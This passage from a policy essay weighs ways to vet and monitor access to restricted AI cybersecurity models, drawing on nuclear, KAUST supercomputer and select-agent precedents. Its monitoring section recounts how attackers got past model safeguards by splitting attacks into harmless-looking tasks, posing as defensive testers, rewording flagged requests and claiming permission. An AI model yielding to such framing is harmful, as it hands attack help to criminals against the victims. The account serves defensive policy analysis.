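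Site visits are also less useful in vetting for AI access. A company that uses radioactive sources needs a storage container, safety signs and a way to load the truck, so an inspector who finds an empty unit has good reason to doubt the company. But a genuine security consultancy might be four people working from home on laptops. For a cloud company ordering thousands of chips, a visit could be as useful as it was in the nuclear tests, because a data centre is hard to fake. For most applicants to a restricted model, the nearest equivalent is probably a conversation with a past client.

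The number of applicants also limits how closely each can be questioned. Kutz and colleagues counted about 22,000 licences for radioactive material in the United States in 2007, of which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission administered only about 4,400. Anthropic can't question hundreds of thousands of potential applicants as closely as two of the regulators questioned GAO's investigators in 2015, but it could do so for the few that want its highest tiers of access.

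On paper, Anthropic's preference for evidence it can confirm at the source avoids some of the failures in these tests, though its lowest tier, Defense Access, looks weaker. The empty-building case suggests that a busy reviewer may not follow even a good written procedure.

### How to test an AI supplier

To covertly test an AI supplier's customer checks, testers would invent companies, some crude and some with a year of plausible history. They would apply for different access tiers and record how many of the companies the supplier admitted.

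The test would need far more than three attempts. A supplier that refused all of 59 false companies could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar companies would get through. To be as confident that the figure was below 1%, it would have to refuse all of 299. These figures assume that reviewers treat each application separately and don't realise that a test is under way.

Testers could vary their applications at random, as the shell-company experiment did. They might give half of the false firms a client reference who can't be reached by phone, and the other half a reference whose phone an accomplice answers. If the supplier admitted both halves equally often, its reviewers probably weren't calling the references. Adding genuine security firms, with their consent, would show how many honest applicants the same reviewers turned away.

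Because suppliers can revoke access to AI, the test should continue after admission. Once approved, a fake company could imitate misuse harmlessly, for example by attacking practice servers that the testers own, and the testers could measure how long the supplier took to notice. A supplier with a mediocre admission check and fast monitoring might do better than one with a strict check and little monitoring.

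Outsiders could not safely run such tests on their own. OpenAI's terms, for example, require an organisation to warrant that its answers are true, so a tester who lied on the form would breach them. The supplier's senior management would have to authorise the test without telling the reviewers, or a public body would need legal authority to run it. GAO had such authority. Findley and his colleagues had clearance from a university ethics board, as *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013) explains.

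A supplier that has tested itself may prefer not to publish the details, since they would show attackers which fake companies gained access. GAO faced the same difficulty in 2022 and left sensitive details of its methods and one finding out of its public report, but it still disclosed that two vendors had shipped the material. An AI supplier could publish the number of attempts and successes for each tier while keeping the fake companies secret.

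## Vetting the organisation and its named users together

The undercover testers invented companies that a careful check could expose. A real hospital or university would pass the same check, even if someone on its staff meant to misuse what it received. To address this, a supplier can approve the organisation and then check each person who will have access. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a Saudi university with American chips, does this for outside users of its supercomputer, and the US government does it for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

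### The chance of at least one insider

The formula used earlier for Anthropic's user limits applies here too. If each of *n* people with access has an independent probability *q* of being a misuser, the chance that they include at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose the chance *q* that any one user is a misuser is 1 in 10,000. This figure is invented, because nobody knows the true one. An organisation that gives access to 10,000 people then has a 63% chance of including at least one misuser. If it gives access to only 20 named users, the chance is 0.2%. A check of the organisation's registration, owners and business would give the same result in both cases, because the organisation is equally genuine.

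Shortening the list can help more than checking everyone on it. If a supplier checked all 10,000 people and caught 90% of misusers, the chance that at least one got through would still be about 9.5%. The check would have to catch 99.8% of misusers to do as well as cutting the list to 20 people.

The 20 people are unlikely to be a random sample of the staff, though. The employees who need a restricted cybersecurity model are also the ones with the skills to misuse it, and an employee with bad intentions may volunteer. If *q* among them were ten times higher, the chance would be about 2%, still far below 63%.

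Misusers may not be independent of each other either. One may recruit another, or a manager may tolerate rule-breaking by a whole team. For the same average *q*, this makes it less likely that an organisation has any misusers, but more likely that an organisation with one has several.

### What each check can catch

| Applicant | Check on the organisation | Check on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Front company with real employees who have clean records | May catch it | Usually passes them |
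| Sanctioned researcher at a genuine university | Usually passes it | May catch them |
| Impostor who claims to work at a genuine university | Passes the university | Passes them if the passport is their own |
| Genuine employee with a clean record and bad intentions | Passes the employer | Usually passes them |

If the supplier checks the organisation and the user separately, a real person who falsely claims to work at a real university can pass both checks. Only the university can confirm whether the person works there. Asking each organisation to nominate its own users provides this missing information, as long as the supplier uses contact details it found independently.

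The hardest case is a genuine employee who misuses their access, because the organisation and the employee may both pass their checks, and the organisation will truthfully confirm that the person works there. Contractors also pose a risk if they can reach an organisation's systems without being on its list of users, as the reported access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment suggests.

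### KAUST's two applications

KAUST's supercomputer, Shaheen III, has one partition of ordinary processors (CPUs) and a newer one of the graphics processors (GPUs) used for AI. KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (October 2024) sets out the rules for the CPU partition. US export controls apply to the machine, so the university must control who uses it as well as where it is located.

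An outside organisation applies first. KAUST (2024) supplies the text of a letter, which a manager signs on the organisation's headed paper. Among other things, the organisation promises not to use the machine for intelligence work or weapons. It also nominates principal investigators, the researchers who will propose projects and approve their colleagues' requests for accounts. KAUST accepts only nominees with a suitable job title.

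Each user then submits an individual application. According to KAUST's *Apply for Access*, outside users must first upload a copy of their passport. A copy is weaker evidence of identity than the original document that Anthropic requires. The nominated investigator's approval partly makes up for this, since the investigator will normally know the colleague whose account they approve.

KAUST checks both the organisation and its users against the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several agencies' lists of restricted parties. It refuses anyone on the list, except that a university committee may approve an organisation that appears only on the Unverified List if the university's lawyers agree. The Unverified List is for parties whose legitimacy American officials could not confirm.

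Nationality matters less than it did in the order that shut down Fable 5. KAUST's rules let nationals of most countries, including China and Russia, use the CPU partition, subject to the screening list and any conditions in the export licence.

The university also examines the proposed work. Before a large project starts, university staff assess whether the software is ready for the machine, and experts in the field review the science. The permitted fields include desalination, climate and crop research. Someone planning misuse would therefore need a convincing scientific proposal, which is harder to produce than a signed promise. But the experts review the applicant's plans, so a competent researcher could submit a good proposal on climate and later run something else.

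Once a project is running, its principal investigator must report at least every three months on everything the team has done on the machine. No one may use another person's login. If several people shared a login, KAUST could see that the account had run a suspicious job but not who had run it.

The procedure depends heavily on the investigator, who proposes the project, approves the users and writes the reports. The investigator could notice a colleague's odd behaviour long before KAUST did, but a dishonest investigator could approve accomplices and falsely describe their work as climate modelling. A second person at the organisation could confirm new users to reduce this risk.

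KAUST can probably give each application a lot of attention because it has few outside partners. According to its training slides, *Shaheen III HPC 101* (2025), the outside investigators come from 19 Saudi universities and 10 Saudi companies and agencies.

### What the GPU partition adds

KAUST took ownership of the partition's 2,800 GPUs in October 2025 under export licence conditions that the US Commerce Department set, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *KAUST Unveils ‘Shaheen III,’ the Most Powerful Supercomputer in Middle East*.

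Much of what KAUST has published about the extra controls concerns logging in. KAUST's user guide, *Shaheen III GPU*, requires people to have a separate account and confirm each login with Duo, a second authentication step. They then work through a virtual desktop, which displays a computer running at the university. Off campus, they must also connect through a private network. These steps make a stolen password less useful, but an approved user can complete all of them. KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026) adds that the working storage is encrypted.

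KAUST also restricts GPU access for people travelling in countries under US arms embargoes (group D:5 in the US export rules), which include China and Russia. This rule depends on users' location rather than their citizenship. A traveller could still ask a colleague in Saudi Arabia to run a job, and the rule against shared logins would not prevent this because the colleague would use their own account.

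Each user can have up to 64 GPUs and must justify a request for more. Under the earlier assumptions, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 230 years on 64 GPUs. The limit may exist mainly to share the machine fairly, but it also prevents one rogue user from secretly training a frontier model. Someone could still train a small model for designing toxins.

The strongest claims about these controls come from *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal. The firm's security practice is the Commerce Department-approved outside consultant for the GPU partition. The paper discloses this interest and recommends making such oversight a standing part of large AI deployments. It says KAUST adapted a research committee from 2009 to cover the licence's requirements on AI models, data and end uses. The paper describes the result as possibly the most demanding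 compliance framework ever applied to an AI deployment.

Alvarez & Marsal cites the machine's speed, its research output and the project's meeting its deadlines as evidence that the approach works. This suggests that strict controls need not stop research, but it doesn't show how many misusers they would stop. Measuring that would require testing the controls. The consultancy also concedes that KAUST had unusual advantages, including years of planning and individually negotiated licence conditions.

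KAUST also offers its own researchers a separate cloud cluster of 128 GPUs, called Orix. KAUST's *Cloud Request on Orix*, a form from June 2026, bars any project with outside collaborators, even informal ones. Users log in with an SSH key, which works much like the passkeys described earlier. The applicant accepts that "any access performed using my registered SSH key will be attributed to me".

That sentence gives the applicant a reason to guard the key, but a log can show only which key was used. If a thief copied it, the university could hold the wrong person responsible. Also, only the principal investigator has to sign the form. It lists the other users by name, email address and university number, but they make no promise on it. KAUST may obtain their agreement at another stage, but a supplier that relied on this form alone would have only the principal investigator's promise about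 how all the users will behave.

### Laboratories with dangerous pathogens

American law has required checks on both organisations and individuals for longer in biology. The government keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could do severe harm, such as the anthrax bacterium. Laboratories must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before holding them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and APHIS, the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service, run the programme jointly.

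Each laboratory names a responsible official, who has the authority to make it follow the rules and deals with the government on its behalf. According to *Security Risk Assessments*, an archived government overview, the FBI checks this official, any alternates, everyone else who asks for access, and the laboratory itself if it is not a government body. KAUST has created a partly similar post, an export control compliance officer. According to the job description, the officer is the main contact for export questions, and the role includes the supercomputing laboratory.

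The FBI requires a completed form and two fingerprint cards for each person checked, and the applicant normally gets the cards from a local police force. Fingerprints help identify someone with a criminal record who applies under a false name. Searching a sanctions list by name, as KAUST does, would miss that person.

The FBI then looks for facts that legally bar someone from access, such as a conviction for a serious crime, illegal drug use or commitment to a mental institution. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that this programme provided a clear standard for access. A clear standard limits arbitrary decisions, but it also leaves officials little scope to act on a suspicion, so a scientist with a grievance and no relevant record would pass.

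| | Outside users of KAUST's CPU partition | Select agent programme |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A manager signs a letter, and KAUST checks a screening list | The laboratory registers and receives inspections |
| Each user | Passport copy and screening list | Fingerprints and FBI check |
| Person inside who answers for others | Principal investigator | Responsible official |
| Later checks | Project reports every three months | Inspections, and a new FBI check at least every three years |

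The programme denied access to 18 people in 2024 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). Calculating the refusal rate also requires the number of people the FBI checked. If that number were, hypothetically, 4,000, the rate would be about one in 220.

The number of refusals also does not show how many misusers the programme stopped, because of the limits described in the first section. Some of the 18 people refused may have had an old conviction but no plan to harm anyone, and laboratories may avoid nominating people they expect to fail.

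The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. CDC did 119, APHIS did 24, and the two agencies did 53 together. The programme covers only a few hundred organisations, so its inspectors can compare a laboratory's records with what they find in the building, but they are less likely to discover what one scientist does there at night.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

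If the FBI was right, Ivins was an insider whom a check on the organisation could not have found. The institute was genuine and had a good reason to hold anthrax, because Ivins worked on vaccines against it. The FBI traced the spores to a flask in his care, but more than 100 people had potential access to the material. Investigators narrowed the list partly by using door records, which showed him working unusually long hours in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters went out. Personal credentials can therefore help identify an attacker even when they fail to prevent the attack.

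The scientific part of the case was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it. It concluded that scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's evidence or decide whether Ivins was guilty.

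The committee did accept that the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which laboratories used in research, so the attacker probably worked with laboratory material or got it from someone who did. The case is therefore reasonable evidence of the danger from insiders, but weaker evidence about this particular insider.

The FBI's checks on individuals began after the 2001 attack, when Congress required them in the Bioterrorism Act of 2002. Ivins kept working with dangerous pathogens for years afterwards, so he apparently passed, even though the FBI later concluded that he had carried out the attack.

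After his death, a panel of behavioural experts reviewed his psychiatric records and concluded that they contained enough information to disqualify him from such work. That information was in medical files and in what he had told the people treating him, so a search for convictions would not have found it.

In 2012, regulators created a top category, Tier 1, for the agents that pose the greatest risk if misused, including the anthrax bacterium. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must now assess whether a person is suitable before granting access and keep assessing them afterwards. They must also give staff a way to report concerns about themselves or a colleague. Regulators also cut the maximum length of an FBI approval from five years to three.

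These changes give more of the vetting to people who see the scientist at work. Colleagues may notice threats or erratic behaviour that appear in no database. But they may be reluctant to report a friend, and a scientist who fears losing access may avoid asking for help. Nobody can tell from the record of attacks how well the new rules work, because such attacks were already extremely rare before 2012.

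An AI supplier could copy the division of labour but leave out the psychiatric assessments, which would be excessive for most access to models. It could verify each named user's identity itself, then ask the employer to confirm every few months that the user still needs access and that their manager has no concerns.

### Who answers for misuse

Suppose an engineer at a Saudi company uses Shaheen III to design a military drone. KAUST can revoke the engineer's access, and the company has signed a letter promising not to use the machine for drones. But the company and the investigator who approved the account may both say that they neither knew about the work nor permitted it.

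Under KAUST's documents, users are responsible for following the rules and can lose access if they break them. Under the earlier *KAUST Supercomputing Laboratory HPC Systems Terms & Conditions of Usage* (Orme, Winfer and Olchowik, 2024), users may also have to pay for damage that their violations cause to the university's computers. That would cover a wrecked system, but not necessarily the harm done by the drone.

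KAUST has the most to lose, because it needs American permission for its chips. GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China* reported that the university's president, Sir Edward Byrne, signalled it would cut ties with China if they put its access to them at risk. The university therefore has a strong incentive to supervise its users. But it may know much less about an outside company's engineer than the company does.

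When the investigator and KAUST both sign off on a user, each may also assume that the other did the checking. The investigator might approve a new user quickly, expecting KAUST to screen them. KAUST might treat the investigator's approval as evidence that the person is trustworthy, although the investigator only confirmed that they work in the same department. The user would then have two approvals without anyone having asked what they intended to do.

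A supplier can reduce this problem by making each party answer for particular facts. The employer knows whether someone works there and needs access, the project leader knows what the work is, and the supplier can check identity documents and usage logs. If the employer confirms someone who left last year, the supplier knows that the employer's check failed. If everyone had only made a general promise to prevent misuse, the supplier could not tell whose check had failed, and the promise would be harder to enforce for the reasons given in the section on signed attestations.

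The law on large AI installations is less settled. Alvarez & Marsal lists the manufacturer, the company that assembles the system, the operator, the outside overseer and the host government among the parties involved, and calls for a future American regime to specify how they divide liability. The consultancy could itself be an overseer, so it has a stake in that division. However liability is divided, the supplier should be able to suspend access before anyone has decided who must pay.

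### When someone leaves

Someone who has left an approved organisation may still have a working login. If an organisation has *n* users, a fraction *r* of them leave each year, and it takes an average of *d* years to close their accounts, the average number of leavers with access at any time is

*n* × *r* × *d*.

Suppose that 15% of users leave their organisation each year and it takes 60 days to close each account. At any given time, an organisation with 10,000 users would have about 250 leavers with live accounts, and one with 20 users would have an average of about 0.5. If the large organisation closed accounts within a day, its figure would fall to about four.

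KAUST disables an account on its CPU partition after more than 60 days without use, and the user must ask staff to restore it. This rule catches forgotten accounts but misses people who have left their employer and still log in every month, who pose the greater risk. Inactivity is therefore a useful fallback, but the main trigger for disabling an account should be notice from the employer that the user has left.

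KAUST handles this better on its smaller Ibex cluster, where its own staff and students have access only while their university accounts are active. Anthropic requires a single managed login for its highest cybersecurity tier, which makes it possible to end an employee's access in the same way, by closing one account.

People at outside organisations are harder to track because KAUST relies on someone else to report their departures. These organisations must tell the university when their authorised signatories change, but its October 2024 rules don't require as explicitly that they report changes among ordinary users. The three-monthly reports would be a convenient place for the investigator to confirm each name on the project.

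Select agent laboratories have a firmer duty. When a laboratory ends someone's access, its responsible official must immediately notify the government and give the reason. The reason matters because a scientist dismissed for threatening colleagues might apply to another laboratory the following month. An AI supplier told only that an account had closed would not know whether the user had been dismissed for making threats or had retired.

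Closing a former employee's login may not end their access, because they might still have an open session, a software key that works without a password, or a second account on another project. The supplier has to find and cancel these too, which is much easier if each one belongs to a named person. If a team has shared a key, cancelling it interrupts everyone's work, so the team may be tempted to leave it active.

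The departing user may also have copies of data or of a model trained on the machine. Orme and colleagues require users who no longer have a legitimate need for the university's data and passwords to delete them from computers the university did not provide. KAUST has little way to confirm that someone has done this at home. For the most sensitive work, preventing users from downloading the material is safer.

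## Arguments over whom to vet and who is shut out

Checking an organisation and all its users takes time and money, so suppliers have to decide where to focus their checks. They can start with organisations or individuals, or admit people fairly freely and monitor what they do. Each choice shuts out some honest users, and some critics think freely downloadable models make all this screening pointless.

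### Organisations first

Anthropic's cybersecurity programme favours organisations, because individuals can join only its lowest tier.

One argument for vetting organisations before individuals is that it requires fewer reviewers. If a careful review takes one working day, one reviewer could check 200 organisations, roughly the size of Project Glasswing last June, in less than a year. At the same pace, checking 100,000 individual applicants in a year would take 400 reviewers.

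An established company also has more to lose than a freelance researcher. If its access leads to a $10 million loss, the victims can sue with some hope of being paid. The company probably has a security team that can notice an employee behaving oddly.

In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, a policy plan from April 2026, OpenAI says it will give priority to firms whose work protects thousands or millions of other people, such as cloud companies and security vendors. It adds that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not run a frontier model themselves, and it plans to reach them through intermediaries, so a hospital could benefit from the model without applying for access.

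This works only if the hospital can find and afford an intermediary. It also does little for volunteers who maintain open-source software without a company behind them, although OpenAI warns in the same plan that flaws in widely used software libraries can put many systems at risk. A large company also has more insiders who could misuse its access than a lone researcher has.

### Individuals first

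OpenAI made the best-known argument for vetting people first in its announcement of 14 April, where it favoured objective criteria over deciding centrally who may defend themselves. It said it hoped to serve legitimate defenders "large and small". In its policy plan, it added that limiting the best tools to a few approved partners "misses the central challenge", because attackers will not wait.

Under this approach, maintainers with no employer can apply, and the supplier has less say over which security firms prosper.

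Vetting individuals also lets a supplier ban the person responsible for misuse, and the ban still applies when that person changes jobs. Banning a whole company punishes innocent colleagues, and the culprit can regain access through a new employer.

OpenAI has not relied on identity alone for its most permissive models. It first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, said that OpenAI's extra application form for its best security tools didn't feel particularly different from Project Glasswing. Two days after announcing the model, OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that capabilities should reach defenders broadly but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

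The two companies therefore disagree less than their statements suggest. Both now admit individuals to a basic tier and reserve the riskiest capabilities mainly for organisations.

Maintainers can also get help without access. OpenAI says its free security-scanning programme has reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. Scanning is useful to a volunteer who wants a list of flaws to fix, but less useful to a researcher who wants to investigate something the scanner doesn't look for.

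### Watching what users do

Supporters of monitoring can argue that users' behaviour is better evidence than a sign-up check, which happens before any misuse, when a dishonest applicant may have left no sign of their intentions. Monitoring can also catch insiders and people using stolen logins, who get past sign-up checks, and it doesn't require honest users to upload a passport.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use monitoring heavily, alongside other measures. OpenAI compares suspicious activity with intelligence about known attackers. It can then make a user log in again, cut their usage limit, move them to a lower tier or remove them.

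A Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in 2025 shows that monitoring can detect misuse, but can do so late. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group's software split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that looked legitimate on their own. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

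Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September because the activity was so sustained. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and alerting victims and the authorities. But the group had already broken into a handful of its targets.

Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long it went unnoticed. But ten days is slow compared with the attacks. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to go from scanning a target to gaining a foothold inside it, with two to ten minutes of human work. There were signs that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams, and closing a Claude account would not have shut those teams out.

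Nobody appears to have checked the operators' claim to work for security firms. Reserving security work for verified firms would have made that lie harder to use. The campaign therefore supports vetting as well as monitoring. Anthropic caught this campaign, so it can't be used to estimate how many similar ones the company missed.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how a single hacker, barely hindered by the suppliers' safeguards, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Researchers at OALABS later obtained the files from a computer he had worked on. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude had flagged nine violations and GPT-5.2 had flagged one. Each time, the hacker reworded the request less aggressively and insisted that he had permission.

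Uren concludes that nobody can distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing the user's intent. A supplier can't solve this just by banning people more readily, because each additional session raises the chance of at least one false flag. Each additional user likewise raises the chance of at least one insider.

If a monitor wrongly flags one honest session in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a professional tester who runs 1,000 sessions a year has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A supplier that banned people at the first flag would therefore lose most such testers within a year. If it waited for ten flags, it would ban almost none of them, but it would not have banned the hacker either, because neither company's model had flagged him ten times.

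Companies could share such signs with each other, as OpenAI proposes. They could also ask the user for proof of permission, but that would again require checking who the user is and who they work for.

### Banned users who come back

The usual reply to those who would rely on monitoring is that a supplier that doesn't know whom it has banned can't keep them out. If it takes *d* days to catch a misuser, and the misuser needs *r* days to get a new account, the share of time in which the misuser has access is

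*d* / (*d* + *r*).

If detection takes ten days, a misuser who can open a new account in a day has access about 91% of the time. If identity checks mean that the misuser needs 60 days to find another person willing to verify an account, the share falls to 14%. Detecting the misuser in one day instead of ten would also cut the share, from 91% to 50%, even without an identity check.

An identity check helps less when the attacker uses someone else's account. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals who used a key stolen from a customer to run attacks for about three weeks, and a political hacker who used stolen keys for a month. The account records identified the keys' owners. One criminal group also sent victims to a fake website that relayed a genuine know-your-customer check, then took over the session the victim had just verified.

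Monitoring and identity checks cover some of each other's gaps. Monitoring may reveal strange new activity on an account, and a supplier that knows who the real owner is can ask them about it.

### Who is shut out

Suppliers publish little about the honest people they refuse. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a refusal rate for its cybersecurity programme. Anthropic says it expects to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and to block some legitimate work by users it has approved.

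Approval can be quick. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton reports that Anthropic blocked a request, then approved the account a few days after receiving an application. One version of Anthropic's guidance sets a target of seven business days for a decision or a request for more information. But approval doesn't always help. In April, a user of the forum Hacker News wrote that completing OpenAI's verification seemed to have unlocked nothing. Helton and the forum user each describe a single case, and people with unusual experiences are probably more likely to write about them.

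Small security firms that work for customers face an extra step. Anthropic normally approves an organisation first for work on the applicant's own systems, and requires a separate application for work on behalf of customers. A four-person consultancy that tests other companies' software therefore needs two approvals, compared with one for a bank that tests its own.

The loudest complaints came in June, when a government order led Anthropic to suspend two models for 18 days. Security leaders at companies including Adobe, Zoom and Sophos argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). This is plausible, since a bank's security team has to obey the rules while a criminal can buy a stolen login. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*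 (2026) that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". The Commerce Department lifted the order two weeks later, so the precedent was weaker than he feared, but companies still have to plan their defences for the possibility of another such order.

A US government decision can matter more than anything users outside the United States put in an application. OpenAI intends to extend trusted access to democratic allies "over time". In RUSI's commentary on the June order, Louise Marie Hurel illustrates the resulting push for national models with a British group, including the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock, that plans a "fully sovereign" one.

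Regional restrictions exclude many people who would do no harm, without reliably stopping those who would. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that users in five biological cases had evaded regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research.

### Appeals

The best available figures on appeals cover bans of all kinds, not refusals by access programmes. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals (about 3.6% of bans) and overturned 1,700 bans (about 3.3% of appeals), according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

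The 1,700 excludes any mistaken bans that users didn't appeal, and an innocent user may open an account with a competitor instead of appealing. If all the bans were mistaken at the same rate as those that users appealed, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 47,000 accounts. The real figure could be lower, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, or higher, if reviewers reject good appeals. A supplier could estimate the real figure by re-examining a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed.

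Applicants also need to know why they were refused in order to appeal. Telling them that their company registration has expired carries little risk and helps them correct it. Revealing which pattern of requests aroused suspicion, however, would teach attackers what to avoid. Suppliers therefore have good reason to keep some details secret, but not to send everyone the same unexplained refusal.

### Privacy

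Biometric Update points out that suppliers have to collect information such as nationality, employer and professional credentials to decide who may use advanced AI. It regards what data they may collect, and how people can challenge a decision, as legal and social questions that technical experts can't settle. Unlike a leaked password, which is easy to replace, a leaked passport scan can be useful to fraudsters for years.

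Relying on monitoring avoids some of this collection but requires the supplier to examine people's work. Stored prompts that describe an unfixed flaw would be valuable to an attacker who broke into the supplier's systems. OpenAI nonetheless warns that users of its more permissive models may face limits on opting out of storage.

When organisations are vetted, their employees don't have to send images of their passports to an AI company. Their employer may have to run background checks on them instead, which may be worse for someone who doesn't trust their employer. Suppliers could reduce the privacy risk to everyone by keeping only the result of an identity check and deleting the images after a short period for appeals.

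### Criteria that nobody can see

In RUSI's commentary, Hurel complains more broadly that each laboratory invents its own rules. She accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers of access, but asks who sets them, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse" for those excluded. She reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have.

She is more critical of governments. The European Union's AI Office can demand access to models under published legal powers, whereas the US executive order of June 2026 uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government sees early. She argues that a label such as "trusted partner" can become a political designation rather than a technical one.

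Hurel wants laboratories and governments to agree now on a shared vocabulary and published criteria for who counts as trusted, and to leave formal standards, which take years, until later. Hurel and colleagues also recommend common access tiers and security controls for outside safety testers.

If suppliers used common criteria, a small firm would not have to prepare a different application for each one. But a mistake in the criteria, like one in a shared record of refusals, could exclude the same people everywhere. That risk seems smaller if suppliers still make their own decisions.

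### Whether open-weight models make screening pointless

Uren makes the broadest objection to screening. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. He thinks governments should instead prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their own computer. Neither monitoring nor any of the checks described so far would apply in that world.

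How soon that might happen depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its index of general capability, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5; an earlier estimate was three months. The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a furniture assembly test.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' cyber skills on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

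| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

The lag has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Aspen Digital quotes XBOW, a security-testing company, as saying that GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos "if it had been released half a year earlier".

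These lags describe how long open-weight models took to match older closed models. They don't predict when one will match Mythos Preview, and AISI warns against using its results that way. Mythos Preview was announced in April, so an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November if the lag of four to seven months had held. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was still well short of the frontier.

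*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test on 41 real browser flaws, the best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

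But Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven out of ten. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no alarms or defenders. Repeated attempts are less attractive against a real company, where a failed attempt can set off an alarm.

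UK AISI and CAISI also tested the American models with their safeguards off. An attacker with an ordinary account would get less help than those results suggest, and might do better with Kimi K3. Screening limits who can get the extra help that an American model with relaxed safeguards offers over Kimi K3, and on these tests that difference was large.

Anthropic describes a criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days while looking for a way to reach an unreleased Claude model. It failed to reach the model, but the effort suggests that the group also thought free models would not serve it as well. Uren's argument is stronger for ordinary hacking, because open-weight models are often good enough for it and screening can do little to stop hackers from using them.

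Three people familiar with the administration's voluntary framework said it would not cover open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. The value of that time depends on how quickly defenders fix what they find. If they fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* months, the share still exposed after *t* months is

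2^(−*t*/*h*).

The speeds in this table are hypothetical.

| Time to fix half the systems | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

A cloud company that can update its software centrally may be nearly finished in four months, while a hospital with equipment its manufacturer no longer supports may have barely started. Three more months would make little difference to the hospital. A lead of this length is therefore most useful to organisations that already have good security, unless someone helps the others to use it.

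The calculation also assumes that defenders have access from the first day. A two-week wait for approval uses up about 12% of a four-month lead. If a supplier wrongly refuses a security firm, the firm and the clients whose systems it would have tested may get no benefit from the lead.
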